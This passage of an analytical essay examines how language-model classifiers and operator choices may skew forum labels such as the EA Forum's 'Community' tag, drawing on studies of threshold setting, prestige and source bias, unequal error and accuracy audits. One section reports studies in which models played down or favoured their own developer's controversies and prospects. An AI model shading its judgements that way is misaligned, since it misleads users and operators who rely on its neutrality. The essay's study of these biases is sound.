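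This gap could let an operator's preference into the labels. Suppose moderators tag the community posts that cause arguments, because they notice those, and miss the quiet ones. In the archive used to train a model, arguments about the community would be tagged "Community" and calm posts on the same subject would not. The model could then treat argument as part of the tag's definition. LessWrong reduced this risk by starting with broad tags, because moderators already made sure that almost every post had at least one.

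The decision about the front page matters more, because a personal blogpost doesn't appear in the main list by default. LessWrong now also has a classifier for this decision, trained on moderators' earlier choices. LessWrong explains in its guide to the front page that moderators sometimes hide comments on personal blogposts from the homepage's discussion feed when a discussion becomes "particularly controversial, political, or unproductive". They don't want to draw extra attention to such discussions or have newcomers see them first, though they don't object to the discussions themselves.

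The moderators haven't always agreed on what the front page is for. One wrote that two colleagues wanted the rule to be about whether a post was timeless, but this moderator thought keeping politics off the front page was too important to give up. The same moderator described the team as "internally divided and/or confused" about such posts. A classifier trained on this team's decisions would learn some mixture of the two rules that isn't written down anywhere.

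Past decisions can also contain guesses about an author's reliability. Someone who builds directories and other resources for people in AI safety reported successfully appealing about half a dozen decisions over several years to keep their posts off the front page. The author suspected the moderators had assumed such pages would soon go out of date. If the original decisions went into the training data without the corrections, the classifier would learn that assumption.

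When a user asked for written criteria that people could read and edit, a member of the LessWrong team replied that moderators reviewed every automatic decision by hand, so the criteria were as easy to inspect as before. The team member wrote that the aim was to get the error close to zero. Reviewing every decision is a strong safeguard against the software's mistakes, but an error here means a decision that the moderators disagree with. If the moderators are harder on controversial posts than their guide implies, a classifier with no errors will also be harder on those posts.

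Decisions made under an old policy can also keep it in force after the policy changes. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling posts before and after they changed their policy. The figures below show the share of posts that each method placed at the correct level of risk, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
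| Examples with their old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Stored cases with updated labels | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The last method, the researchers' own, classifies a new post by a vote among the most similar stored cases. Moderators adapt it to a new policy by relabeling the affected cases. The two methods that relied on examples or training from before the policy change each lost about eleven percentage points. An operator that announces a more tolerant rule but keeps its old examples will still enforce part of the old rule, perhaps without knowing it.

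The mix of stored cases also matters. With equal numbers of cases at each level, the method found 76.6% of the posts at the level it handled worst. When the most common level had eight times as many cases as the rarest, that figure fell to 51.4%. A forum's archive could easily be lopsided in this way if moderators recorded the contentious posts they moved but not the ones they read and left alone.

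### The threshold and unclear cases

Operators can set a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Liu and colleagues list this among the usual methods, and the arithmetic is short. If the model gives a post a probability p of fitting the label, then leaving the post unlabelled has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false negative). Labelling it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). Labelling is the cheaper choice when:

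p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

An operator that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should use a threshold of 0.5. One that thinks a stray quarrel on the front page is 1.5 times as bad as a mislabelled essay should use 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The post that scored 0.45 then loses its place because of the operator's preference, expressed as the factor of 1.5. That factor can't be derived from the criterion, which only describes which posts fit.

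The threshold may matter less in practice than this suggests. Liu and colleagues found that models that reason before answering rarely give middling scores. Such a model has usually reached a conclusion before it produces its label, so the score is close to 0 or 1. Few posts would then score between 0.4 and 0.5, so moving the threshold between those values would change few labels.

One of the researchers' two remedies was to have the model reason about the same post several times and average the scores. If it favoured the label in nine runs out of twenty, the average would be about 0.45, which describes an unclear case better than a confident answer from a single run. The other was to have the model answer, work through some narrower questions and then answer again. On one of their three tasks, this raised the share of violations the model could catch from 5% to 59%, while keeping nine in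 ten of its flags correct.

A forum that queries a model once and uses the answer has to rely on the prompt's wording to set how the model handles doubt. Discourse offers forum owners a sample tagging prompt that includes the line "Be conservative - only tag what you're confident about". This line favours leaving posts untagged, and an owner who wanted fewer arguments on the main page could reverse it in a few words. The prompt also requires a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the model writes this score as part of its answer, and it is not a measured probability.

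An operator can also send unclear cases to a person. The system that Lu and colleagues built does this when no stored case is similar enough to the new post. Human review takes staff time, which most operators are trying to save.

### The model and its role

The operator chooses which model to use, and many prompts begin by giving the model a role. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) examines how a role with a political outlook affects a model's decisions. The researchers gave six models 200,000 invented character descriptions and had them answer the Political Compass Test as each character. This questionnaire places people on an economic and a social scale. The researchers then had the models play characters with extreme positions while judging whether material was harmful, including 10,000 statements from a collection of hate speech and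 ordinary text, and a set of memes.

Assigning the models political characters made little difference to their overall accuracy, but characters with different politics differed in how readily they called something harmful. Characters with the same politics agreed more with each other, especially in larger models, and the gap between opposing camps grew. In a further test with politically targeted material, the models tended to defend their character's side.

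No forum is likely to tell its tagger to play a political extremist, and the researchers chose extreme characters on purpose. They cite Hu and Collier, who found that a role often explains less than a tenth of the variation in labels on subjective questions. A line such as "You help keep this forum welcoming to newcomers" would probably change far fewer labels. The result still matters for anyone checking a tagger, because the usual check is overall accuracy, which barely changed.

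An operator's preference can enter through the choice of model, even if the model is given no role. Suppose staff try three models on last month's posts and keep the one whose labels look right to them. If they think heated posts belong in a separate section, they will tend to choose the model that puts them there.

### The labels that a person rechecks

Suppose a model wrongly labels ten posts that praise a forum's main organisations and ten that criticise them. Staff then correct eight of the labels on the favourable posts, whose authors know whom to ask, and two of the labels on the critical ones. Readers now see two mislabelled favourable posts and eight mislabelled critical ones, even though the model wasn't biased and each correction was right.

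On the EA Forum, complaints appear to prompt at least some of the rechecking. Arepo's August 2025 complaint about the Community label linked to a post that plainly deserved the label but didn't have it. Less than three hours later, a commenter noticed that the post now had it. Arepo also suspected that posts that got more attention were more likely to be labeled, because many posts with little karma dropped off the page before anyone tagged them. A model that labels every post immediately removes that problem for the first decision, but corrections still depend on attention.

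The labels had plenty of inconsistencies to correct. Arepo listed eighteen recent posts and invited readers to guess which ones had the label. A retrospective on an effective altruism summit in Santiago had it but a reflection on a similar conference in London did not, and an overview of whether effective altruism is neocolonial had it but survey results on what the public thinks of effective altruism did not. One reader who guessed badly reasonably objected that Arepo had picked hard cases. But Vaintrob, who had written the original guidance, replied that she fairly often saw posts on the front page that she thought were mislabeled, including some that wrongly had the label and some that wrongly lacked it.

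The pair of conference posts looks like random error, since it is hard to see what an operator would gain from it. The other pair could reflect either a dislike of controversy or a labeller who counts a survey as research. Eighteen hand-picked posts can't show which explanation is right.

### Kulveit's essay on charity

Jan Kulveit's dispute with the Forum, on record by March 2025, shows several of these routes at once. His essay argued that the word "charity" causes confusion because people with quite different ideas about doing good all use it. The Forum immediately gave the essay the Community label. Kulveit withdrew it from the Forum, posted a complaint in its place and left the essay up on LessWrong. He pointed out that the label was missing from some posts by a large funder about money for effective altruism groups, and from a post about the admissions bar for EA Global, the movement's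 main conferences.

Cheng apologised and explained that the Forum had lost staff and moderators over the past year, and that a language model now made most of the Community decisions with "a bit of human oversight". She thought the system made too many mistakes, but she hadn't found time to fix it. One participant, who hadn't known that a model was involved, thanked her for the explanation.

She then went through the posts using the four tests on the label's page. The essay is hard to fit under most of them. It concerns the meaning of a word that people outside the movement use every day, so it isn't mainly about effective altruism as a culture. Someone who wants to do good but doesn't care about the movement could still find it useful. It arguably asks the community to change how it talks, but Cheng didn't rely on that. She thought the label had come from the fourth test, about "an ongoing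 conversation, scandal or discourse". The essay refers to past criticisms of effective altruism, and an outsider wouldn't know the background.

Cheng had only skimmed the essay and was working out after the fact why the model might have labelled it. Her explanation also stretches the test in two ways. It treats an essay that refers to a conversation as if it were about that conversation, and it treats a conversation as irrelevant to outsiders if they lack the background to follow it. Applied this way, the test would count nearly any essay that mentions earlier arguments about effective altruism as a community post, including one about how to help the poor.

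Even on a strict reading, the word "ongoing" can make a text's label depend on whether people are arguing about its subject when it appears. A general essay on how charities should handle conflicts of interest wouldn't meet the test in a quiet month. During a scandal about one organisation's conflicts of interest, a labeller could reasonably decide that the same essay was part of the discourse.

In his reply warning against a broad reading of this clause, Kulveit wrote that the references to current discussions were not central to his essay, and that people had made similar points for years. He planned to repost it without those links, and he thought authors should make most of these decisions themselves. Removing the links might well have worked, but readers would have found it harder to tell which arguments he was answering.

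Both sides got some of what they wanted. Cheng labelled the two posts about funding for university groups and the one about conference admissions, which she thought was borderline. She still couldn't decide about Kulveit's essay after reading it more closely, so a colleague decided for her and she took the label off. She said she had tried hard to apply the definition as written, and expected the team to revisit it.

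All four labelling decisions that Kulveit questioned changed. He chose posts whose labels looked wrong to him, so these changes can't be used to estimate an error rate. The criterion has no clear answer for some posts, and no choice of model would fix that. A member of staff read the essay twice with the definition in front of her and was still undecided.

There is moderate evidence that the staff's preference got into the labels, and it points more to the wording of the definition than to anyone's intentions. The staff corrected mistakes in both directions, including by labelling a major funder's posts, which would be unexpected if they were using the label to protect institutions. Nothing in the exchange suggests that they had told the model to sideline criticism. But they had wanted a less tense Forum, the definition they gave to labellers mentioned scandals and ongoing discourse, and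 the best explanation Cheng could find for the label relied on that clause.

### Who applies the Community label now

A few months later, the Forum seemed to give a different account of its system. In the discussion under Arepo's post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested having a language model decide which posts were about the community, and publishing its prompt. Will Aldred, writing as one of the people involved in running the Forum, replied on 1 September 2025 that the team had experimented with language models for tagging and other jobs, such as reviewing new users, but that none had been "accurate enough to rely on".

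Cheng said a model was making most of the Community decisions by March, but Aldred said that by September no model was good enough. The Forum may have stopped using the model in between. Aldred may also have meant that no model could do the job without people checking it, which would fit Cheng's account, since Cheng thought the system made too many mistakes. Or one of them may have been describing only part of the system.

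The other evidence slightly favours the second explanation. In the discussion with Kulveit, someone said they often made these decisions themselves, so people were involved even when the model did most of the labelling. In August, Arepo noticed that the menu for adding topics to a post would briefly suggest "Community", so some software was still predicting the label, although suggesting a label in a menu is different from applying it to a post. Vaintrob mentioned that people sometimes raised unclear cases in the staff's chat channel. This looks like a mixed system in which software proposes labels and people sometimes intervene, but the Forum hasn't described it that way.

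In 2026, the Forum became more willing to automate a different label, one for AI-written posts. Under a policy updated on 3 July (EA Forum, 2026), it began trying out automatic labels based on a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Authors previously had to disclose their use of AI themselves, and some disclosed too much and others too little. Moderators were already using Pangram internally and considered it very accurate.

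Tremlett announced the Featured page that month and explained what the Community label would do, but didn't say whether a moderator, an author or a model would apply it. The Forum is short of staff, so software probably still does some of the labelling, but that is a guess.

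## Biases the model adds without being told to

A language model can skew labels even if its operator has no preference about controversy and has written a careful prompt. The model learned from human writing, including whatever prejudices the writers had, and its developer then trained it further to give answers that people approve of. Both stages can leave biases that affect labels on any site that uses the model.

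Researchers find these biases by comparing a model's labels with human ones, or by changing one detail of a text, such as the author's name, and checking whether the model's answer changes. They have done this with tweets, academic papers, business plans and test sentences about social groups, but apparently not with posts from an expert forum. Some of the results apply to such posts better than others.

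### Strong opinions that become neutral

People answering surveys sometimes give the answer that sounds acceptable instead of the true one, which survey researchers call social-desirability bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar bias in three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using six tweet-labelling tasks. In one task, the models labelled 280 tweets as in favour of abortion, against it or neither. According to the reference labels, 67.5% were against. The table gives the share of tweets that each model labelled "against" under four prompts.

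| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Added words about safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Model described as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Model reasons first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Every figure is too low because the models classified many opposed tweets as neutral. Someone who relied on Zephyr's totals would think opinion was divided, even though two thirds of the tweets were on one side. Asking Mistral for safety and fairness, as a forum might easily do, made its undercount worse. Letting the models reason first made Mistral's figure ten points more accurate but Qwen2.5's three points less accurate.

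A forum that used such a model to count the members opposed to a decision would undercount them. The effect on sidelining is less obvious, because a model that classifies a fierce critique as neutral may also miss the controversy and leave the post in the main list. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from short tweets about one unusually divisive subject and from models far weaker than those a forum could use today.

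With labels for bad behaviour, two of the models leaned the other way. Mistral labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen2.5 labelled 53.3%. Zephyr, on a related task, missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets. Kotte suggests that some models are reluctant to use an unpleasant label, while others overuse it to avoid seeming permissive. A forum can't know which way its model leans without testing it, and switching models could reverse the lean.

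### Names and prestige

The largest prestige effect comes from a very small test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a model which of two described businesses was more likely to succeed, then added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed one of them. Kazemi, a co-author of the paper, served as the unknown name. Naming Thiel or Musk instead of Kazemi raised the model's preference for the backed business by 12 to 13 percentage points.

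The test used one pair of businesses and twenty answers for each name, so the result may not be typical. The name may also have been relevant, because the question was about success and a rich investor's support can help a company survive.

Experiments with academic papers avoid this problem, because a paper's text is equally good whichever university appears on it. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed each paper with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

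Most comparisons ended in a tie, but when they didn't, the models usually favored the highly ranked university. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini favored the highly ranked university in 15.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so in 25.2% and 7.4%. An author's publication record mattered more. Every model rated the same paper higher in 20 to 50% of comparisons when its author had a hundred publications in top venues instead of none, and rarely rated it lower.

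Some of the reviews mentioned the university openly. One took an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as "a good sign", and another treated the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources.

The effect on decisions was smaller than the effect on ratings. When papers that the conference had rejected carried the name of a highly ranked university, the model QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of them, compared with 17.5% when the university was lower-ranked. A label is also a yes-or-no decision, so prestige would change it only for posts already close to the threshold.

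A model's final answers can hide part of this preference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a finer score, the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The final ratings of Ministral 8B, a small model, were tied in 94.2% of comparisons for accepted papers. On the finer score, it favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. These win rates count even tiny differences, so they show a consistent preference but not its size. Still, an operator that applies a threshold to a model's probabilities would be using the numbers that show the preference most clearly.

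*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more directly and found it modest. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and collected 402,500 answers. They attributed the papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a little-known public university in Massachusetts or California. The lesser-known universities lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. They also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference statistically.

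All ten papers were good enough to publish, so few answers were near the point of rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker work. They found overall differences by gender and race of 0.3% or less in every outcome. They suggest that developers have trained models to correct for gender and race but not for institutional status.

In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) also found systematic authorship bias when they attached famous names or invented CVs to abstracts.

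All of these experiments asked for a judgement of quality or promise, whereas the Community label is supposed to describe a topic. An announcement about a giving pledge is about the effective altruism movement whoever wrote it. The author's prestige could have more influence where the criterion requires a judgement, such as whether a post would interest someone outside the movement. A model might treat a well-known researcher's complaint as a contribution to research, and the same complaint from a newcomer as community talk. That would hurt critics who lack a position or reputation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

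### When only the stated source changes

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its source, producing 192,000 ratings. With no source given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writing model and rating model. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less.

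DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. In one case it rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the rating depended on whether the author was supposed to hold that opinion.

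If that pattern extended to organisations, it could affect an employee who criticises an employer, or a long-standing supporter who turns against a cause. Extending it from nationality to employment is speculative, and the huge drop came from a single statement on a subject that is politically sensitive for a Chinese developer.

Models also judge work differently depending on who they are told made it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of ingredients for a story and then score the sets from 1 to 7. Some prompts called a set "your own selection" and others attributed it to "another language model". Sets that a model had chosen averaged 4.92 when described as its own and 4.50 when attributed to another model. Sets from other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same descriptions. Scores were about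 0.4 points higher when a set was described as the model's own, and almost the same whether or not the model had actually chosen it.

When given no description, most of the models still scored their own sets higher on average. But this preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same score. This is encouraging for a forum, which can leave the description out.

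The most recent evidence, from October 2026, is in *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10, producing 10,944 scores. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document from Chen" or "Document from ChatGPT". Labelling a document as AI-written typically changed its average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, down for two of the models and up for Claude.

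The effects vary from text to text and can be larger than the averages. Gemini scored one document 0.24 points higher when it came from "Chen" than when it came from "Sergey", and another 0.35 points lower, but the average difference across all four documents was only about 0.05. Changing the filename could shift Claude's score for one document by as much as 0.85. A follow-up with 90 AI-written texts again found that the effect of a filename depended on the text.

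A forum could check whether authors with Chinese names got worse labels on average and find almost no difference, even though the names had led to better labels for some authors and worse labels for others. These random-looking errors aren't bias against critics, but they are still unfair to the person whose post loses its place.

The obvious remedy is to keep the author's name, biography and other details out of the prompt. Howell and colleagues point out that this is easier with software than with human reviewers, since a model receives only what the operator sends it. But removing the name may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of their ten papers without internet access, and the researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts to stop it. Prolific forum writers may be just as recognisable, because models learn from public websites, where these writers have left years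 of posts.

### Errors that depend on whom a text is about

A model may treat some subjects differently from others even when it knows nothing about the author. This is called unequal error, meaning that a classifier makes mistakes more often on one kind of text. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, looked for it with HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. They filled in each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and immigrants, so that the versions differed only in the group named.

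In tests in September 2026, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash each had a balanced accuracy (the average of a model's success rates on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 95% on the whole HateCheck collection. But Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, compared with an average of about five when the same sentences were about one of the other six groups. That gap is 8.3 percentage points, and DeepSeek's was 4.4.

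The models' explanations suggest a reason. The models often described hostility towards women as a personal quarrel, but the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Hy4's explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women but caught at least one of the others. This pattern is too regular to dismiss, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

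Defining the category in more detail did not clearly fix the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was clearly more than chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a clearer effect than either change for women.

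A forum could have the same problem if it added a line to its prompt saying that criticism of a charity's results is not a community post. The line might help, but adding it doesn't show that the model follows it. Listing some kinds of acceptable criticism could also make the model harsher on unlisted kinds.

Some of the apparent difference in error rates between groups comes from the test material. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. Much of the difference arose because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, for only some of the groups. On identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. A count showing that critics' posts get a label more often would need the same caution, because critics may also write more about the movement itself. Comparing posts that match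 in everything except their stance avoids this problem.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in older commercial services. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to moderation tools from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's text-moderation service marked 385 as toxic. OpenAI's and Amazon's tools did better overall, but every service tended to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign that a text was hateful.

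A classifier could learn this bias from its training data. In one of the study's datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for these groups were hate speech. A system trained on similar material would learn to associate words like "gay" or "Muslim" with hate speech, and would then be more likely to flag harmless sentences that used them.

Some words on an expert forum probably have a similar history. Much of what forum users have written about FTX concerns the scandal, so a model might associate the name with community argument and mislabel a technical post on cryptocurrency regulation that mentions it. The same could happen with any organisation that people mention mainly to complain about it. This is a guess about forum vocabulary, but there is good evidence for the mechanism.

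### Quoting an offence in order to discuss it

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges a hateful remark, and it often has to repeat the remark. MiniMax wrongly labelled as hateful 27 of the 173 (16%) HateCheck examples that quote hate speech to oppose it. In its explanations, it identified the words as a quotation but still counted them against the text. Wang and Song found these errors spread evenly across the targeted groups, so the quotation itself seems to have caused them.

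Hartmann and colleagues found the same problem in commercial tools. They drew a random sample of 928 harmless texts that at least one service had flagged, and worked out what had gone wrong. Counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9% of each service's errors, and statements that merely described a group or its situation accounted for 9 to 35%. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech.

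Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same word can be friendly or hostile. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had judged reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post.

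Two details of the study may make the systems look worse than they are. WildGuard was mainly designed to check people's requests to chatbots, not posts. The human judges answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which a system often can't tell from the text. Expert forums also have little need for a slur detector, and accusations in a careful post usually come with more context than a slur in a tweet.

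Forum users who write carefully about a scandal quote the accusations, the leaked messages and the official denials. A classifier that reacts to the quoted words will mislabel these users more often than those who complain in general terms, so it will penalise critics for showing their evidence.

Whether a label is a mistake depends on the criterion. The EA Forum's fourth test covers posts about an ongoing scandal that wouldn't matter to someone outside the community. A post about who in the movement should have noticed the fraud at FTX probably meets that test, so the label would be correct even if its effect were regrettable. An essay on how charities should choose their trustees, with FTX as one of its examples, doesn't meet it. A model that can't distinguish discussing a quarrel from taking part in one is likely to label both. Kulveit's essay on the word "charity", which the Forum labelled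 apparently because it cited earlier criticism, is the closest known example.

### Criticism of institutions and of the model's developer

No published study seems to have tested whether language models label criticism of an institution, or of the company that made the model, differently from matching praise. Such tests would provide the most direct evidence on critics' complaints about sidelining, and studies of hate speech and peer review can't replace them.

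*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting results. They used 25 prompt templates to ask 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some companies' models played down their own maker's controversies compared with those of other companies, while others did not. The paper leaves open whether the developers intended this.

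*Value Leakage* (2026) tested for favouritism in forecasts. A user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave answers more favourable to Anthropic, their developer, than to other companies. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google.

These results matter for forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum, where critics of the leading AI companies post. Operators who want a good model for labelling will probably get it from one of those companies. A model that softens its account of a scandal won't necessarily mislabel a post about it, but it might treat the post as a minor quarrel and sideline it, or treat it as uncontroversial and leave it alone. An operator could reduce the risk by labelling posts about an AI company with a different company's model, although that model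 might be biased against its maker's rivals.

### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

An accuracy figure doesn't show which posts a classifier got wrong, and a clear gap for one group may barely change the figure. The 325 hateful templates that Wang and Song used make 2,275 sentences across the seven groups. If Hy4 had treated sentences about women like those about the other groups, it would have caught about 27 more sentences, or 1.2% of the total. Its balanced accuracy on these templates would have risen by about 0.6 percentage points, which few operators would notice.

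Totals can be even more misleading. Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets in Kotte's 500 hate-speech examples and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. These errors cancelled out, so it labelled 43.0% of the examples hateful, exactly matching the share in the reference labels. On a forum, a model could likewise put the right number of posts in the Community section while wrongly leaving out organisations' announcements and including critics' essays.

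Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, point out that labels that are 95% accurate can still lead to a badly wrong conclusion if the errors in the other 5% are correlated with whatever is being studied. For example, a model might tend to mislabel criticism as "community". If a forum then used the labels to find out whether community posts were more critical than other posts, the answer would be partly a result of the model's errors.

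Two common safeguards may not help much. An operator can have a person review only the posts the model is unsure about, but MiniMax's self-reported confidence was at least 90% for 84% of its mistakes. An operator can also run several models and look for disagreement. Wang and Song found 26 test sentences that all four of their models got wrong, when about three would be expected if the models' mistakes were independent. Nearly all of these were personal abuse or attacks on targets outside the protected groups, which the models labeled hate speech although HateCheck's definition excludes them. If every model applies a broader category than the written one, their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

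The operator's own judgement is the remaining check, but it fails when the operator shares the model's bias. Suppose staff label 100 posts as a test and wrongly give the Community label to eight critical essays because they find such arguments tiresome. A model with the same bias makes the same eight mistakes and scores 100%, while a model that follows the published criterion perfectly scores 92%. Staff who choose the higher score will pick the biased model, believing it is more accurate.

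The model's explanations can add to the false confidence. When Chance and Chang put definitions into the prompt, the models began using words from those definitions to justify both reclaimed and derogatory labels. To a moderator, such an explanation would appear to apply the forum's own criterion carefully. Moderators are less likely to look further when they already agree with a label, because it doesn't surprise them.

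### Human moderators and better prompts

People have many of the same biases, so they may be no better than a biased model. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' names reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. Popov cites an experiment in which referees rated the same paper as newer, more relevant and better written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. Howell and colleagues didn't have people review their ten papers, so they can't say whether prestige influenced GPT-4o-mini more or less than it would have influenced a human editor.

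Models also do well at ordinary labelling. Camuffo and colleagues, who focus mostly on what goes wrong, note that early experiments found that models matched or beat both paid online workers and expert coders on many tasks, at much lower cost. The four models that Wang and Song tested labelled the great majority of HateCheck's sentences correctly, including most of the hateful ones about women. A small volunteer team that labels posts late and inconsistently could easily do worse.

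In Chance and Chang's experiment, prompts that explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two specialised moderation systems, but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, one of the specialised systems, improved the most, mainly because it became more lenient about everything. It wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed posts but risked missing more hostile ones. Operators who care more about keeping good posts visible than about blocking quarrels might accept that trade-off.

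A prompt can also name the kinds of writing that a model tends to misread. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes a prompt for judging toxic comments that lists what should count as safe. The list covers reporting someone else's insults without endorsing them, disputing moderation decisions without personal attacks, and criticising organisations or systems. A forum could adapt these exemptions almost word for word, although Wang and Song's experience with definitions is a reason to test them on real posts first.

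Instructions to be fair have a weaker record. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which such instructions reduced bias only superficially or unreliably, and they recommend hiding identities instead. Popov also suggests averaging the answers of several models. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models make, but it should help where they err in different directions, as they often do. When Camuffo and colleagues asked six models to choose between the same two businesses, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second in 85% of its answers.

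## Do critics' posts get the label more often?

On the EA Forum they probably do. That alone says little about whether the labelling is fair, because complaints about the Community label tend to run together several claims that need different evidence:

- Critical posts get the label more often than other posts. Anyone who has the labels and a way to identify criticism can check this by counting.
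- Critical posts get the label wrongly more often. This is unequal error, and checking it takes a judgement about which posts deserve the label.
- The operator intends this. Checking it takes evidence about instructions and decisions as well as labels.

A well-meaning operator could be running a badly biased model, and an operator that dislikes criticism could fail to affect the labels at all.

### Why a raw count can't show bias

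Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, and 100 of them are critical. Half of the critical posts are about the community, because people who criticise a movement often write about it. Only a tenth of the other 900 are. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the posts about the community and wrongly labels 5% of the rest, whatever the author's stance.

| | Critical posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 100 | 900 |
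| Fit the criterion | 50 | 90 |
| Fit, and get the label | 45 | 81 |
| Don't fit, but get the label | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Share with the label | 47.5% | 13.5% |

Critical posts are three and a half times as likely to get the label, although the classifier treats both kinds of post identically. If the classifier were biased and wrongly labeled 20% of the critical posts that don't fit, it would mislabel 10 of them instead of 2.5. This fourfold increase in the error rate would raise the share of critical posts with the label by only 7.5 percentage points, to 55%. Someone who saw only the 55% couldn't distinguish this forum from one with an unbiased classifier where 59% of critical posts were about the community.

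The share of labels that are wrong can also mislead. Even with the biased classifier, only 10 of the 55 labels on critical posts (18%) are wrong, compared with a third of the labels on other posts. The operator could truthfully report that its labels on criticism were its most reliable. The false-positive rate, which is the share of posts that don't fit the criterion but get the label anyway, would reveal the bias.

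Missed labels can also put critics at a disadvantage, even if every label is deserved. This would happen, for example, if the classifier labelled 90% of the critical posts about the community but only 60% of the favourable ones. Arepo's complaint was partly about this, since he worried that posts by the Centre for Effective Altruism and its close supporters were not getting the label. An audit that counted only false positives would miss this difference.

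There has been a similar argument about raw rates on X, where the Community Notes programme lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading. They found no meaningful overrepresentation of Republicans among X's users that could explain the gap. They also argue that political bias can't explain it, because the programme relies on agreement across a diverse group of users rather than on professional fact-checkers.

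They conclude that Republicans shared more misleading posts. Whether or not one accepts this conclusion, the argument for it depends on who flagged the posts, because the ratio of 2.3 wouldn't have been enough on its own. The same defence doesn't apply to the EA Forum, where a small staff and their software assign the labels without needing the agreement of the Forum's critics.

### Criticism of ideas and criticism of the community

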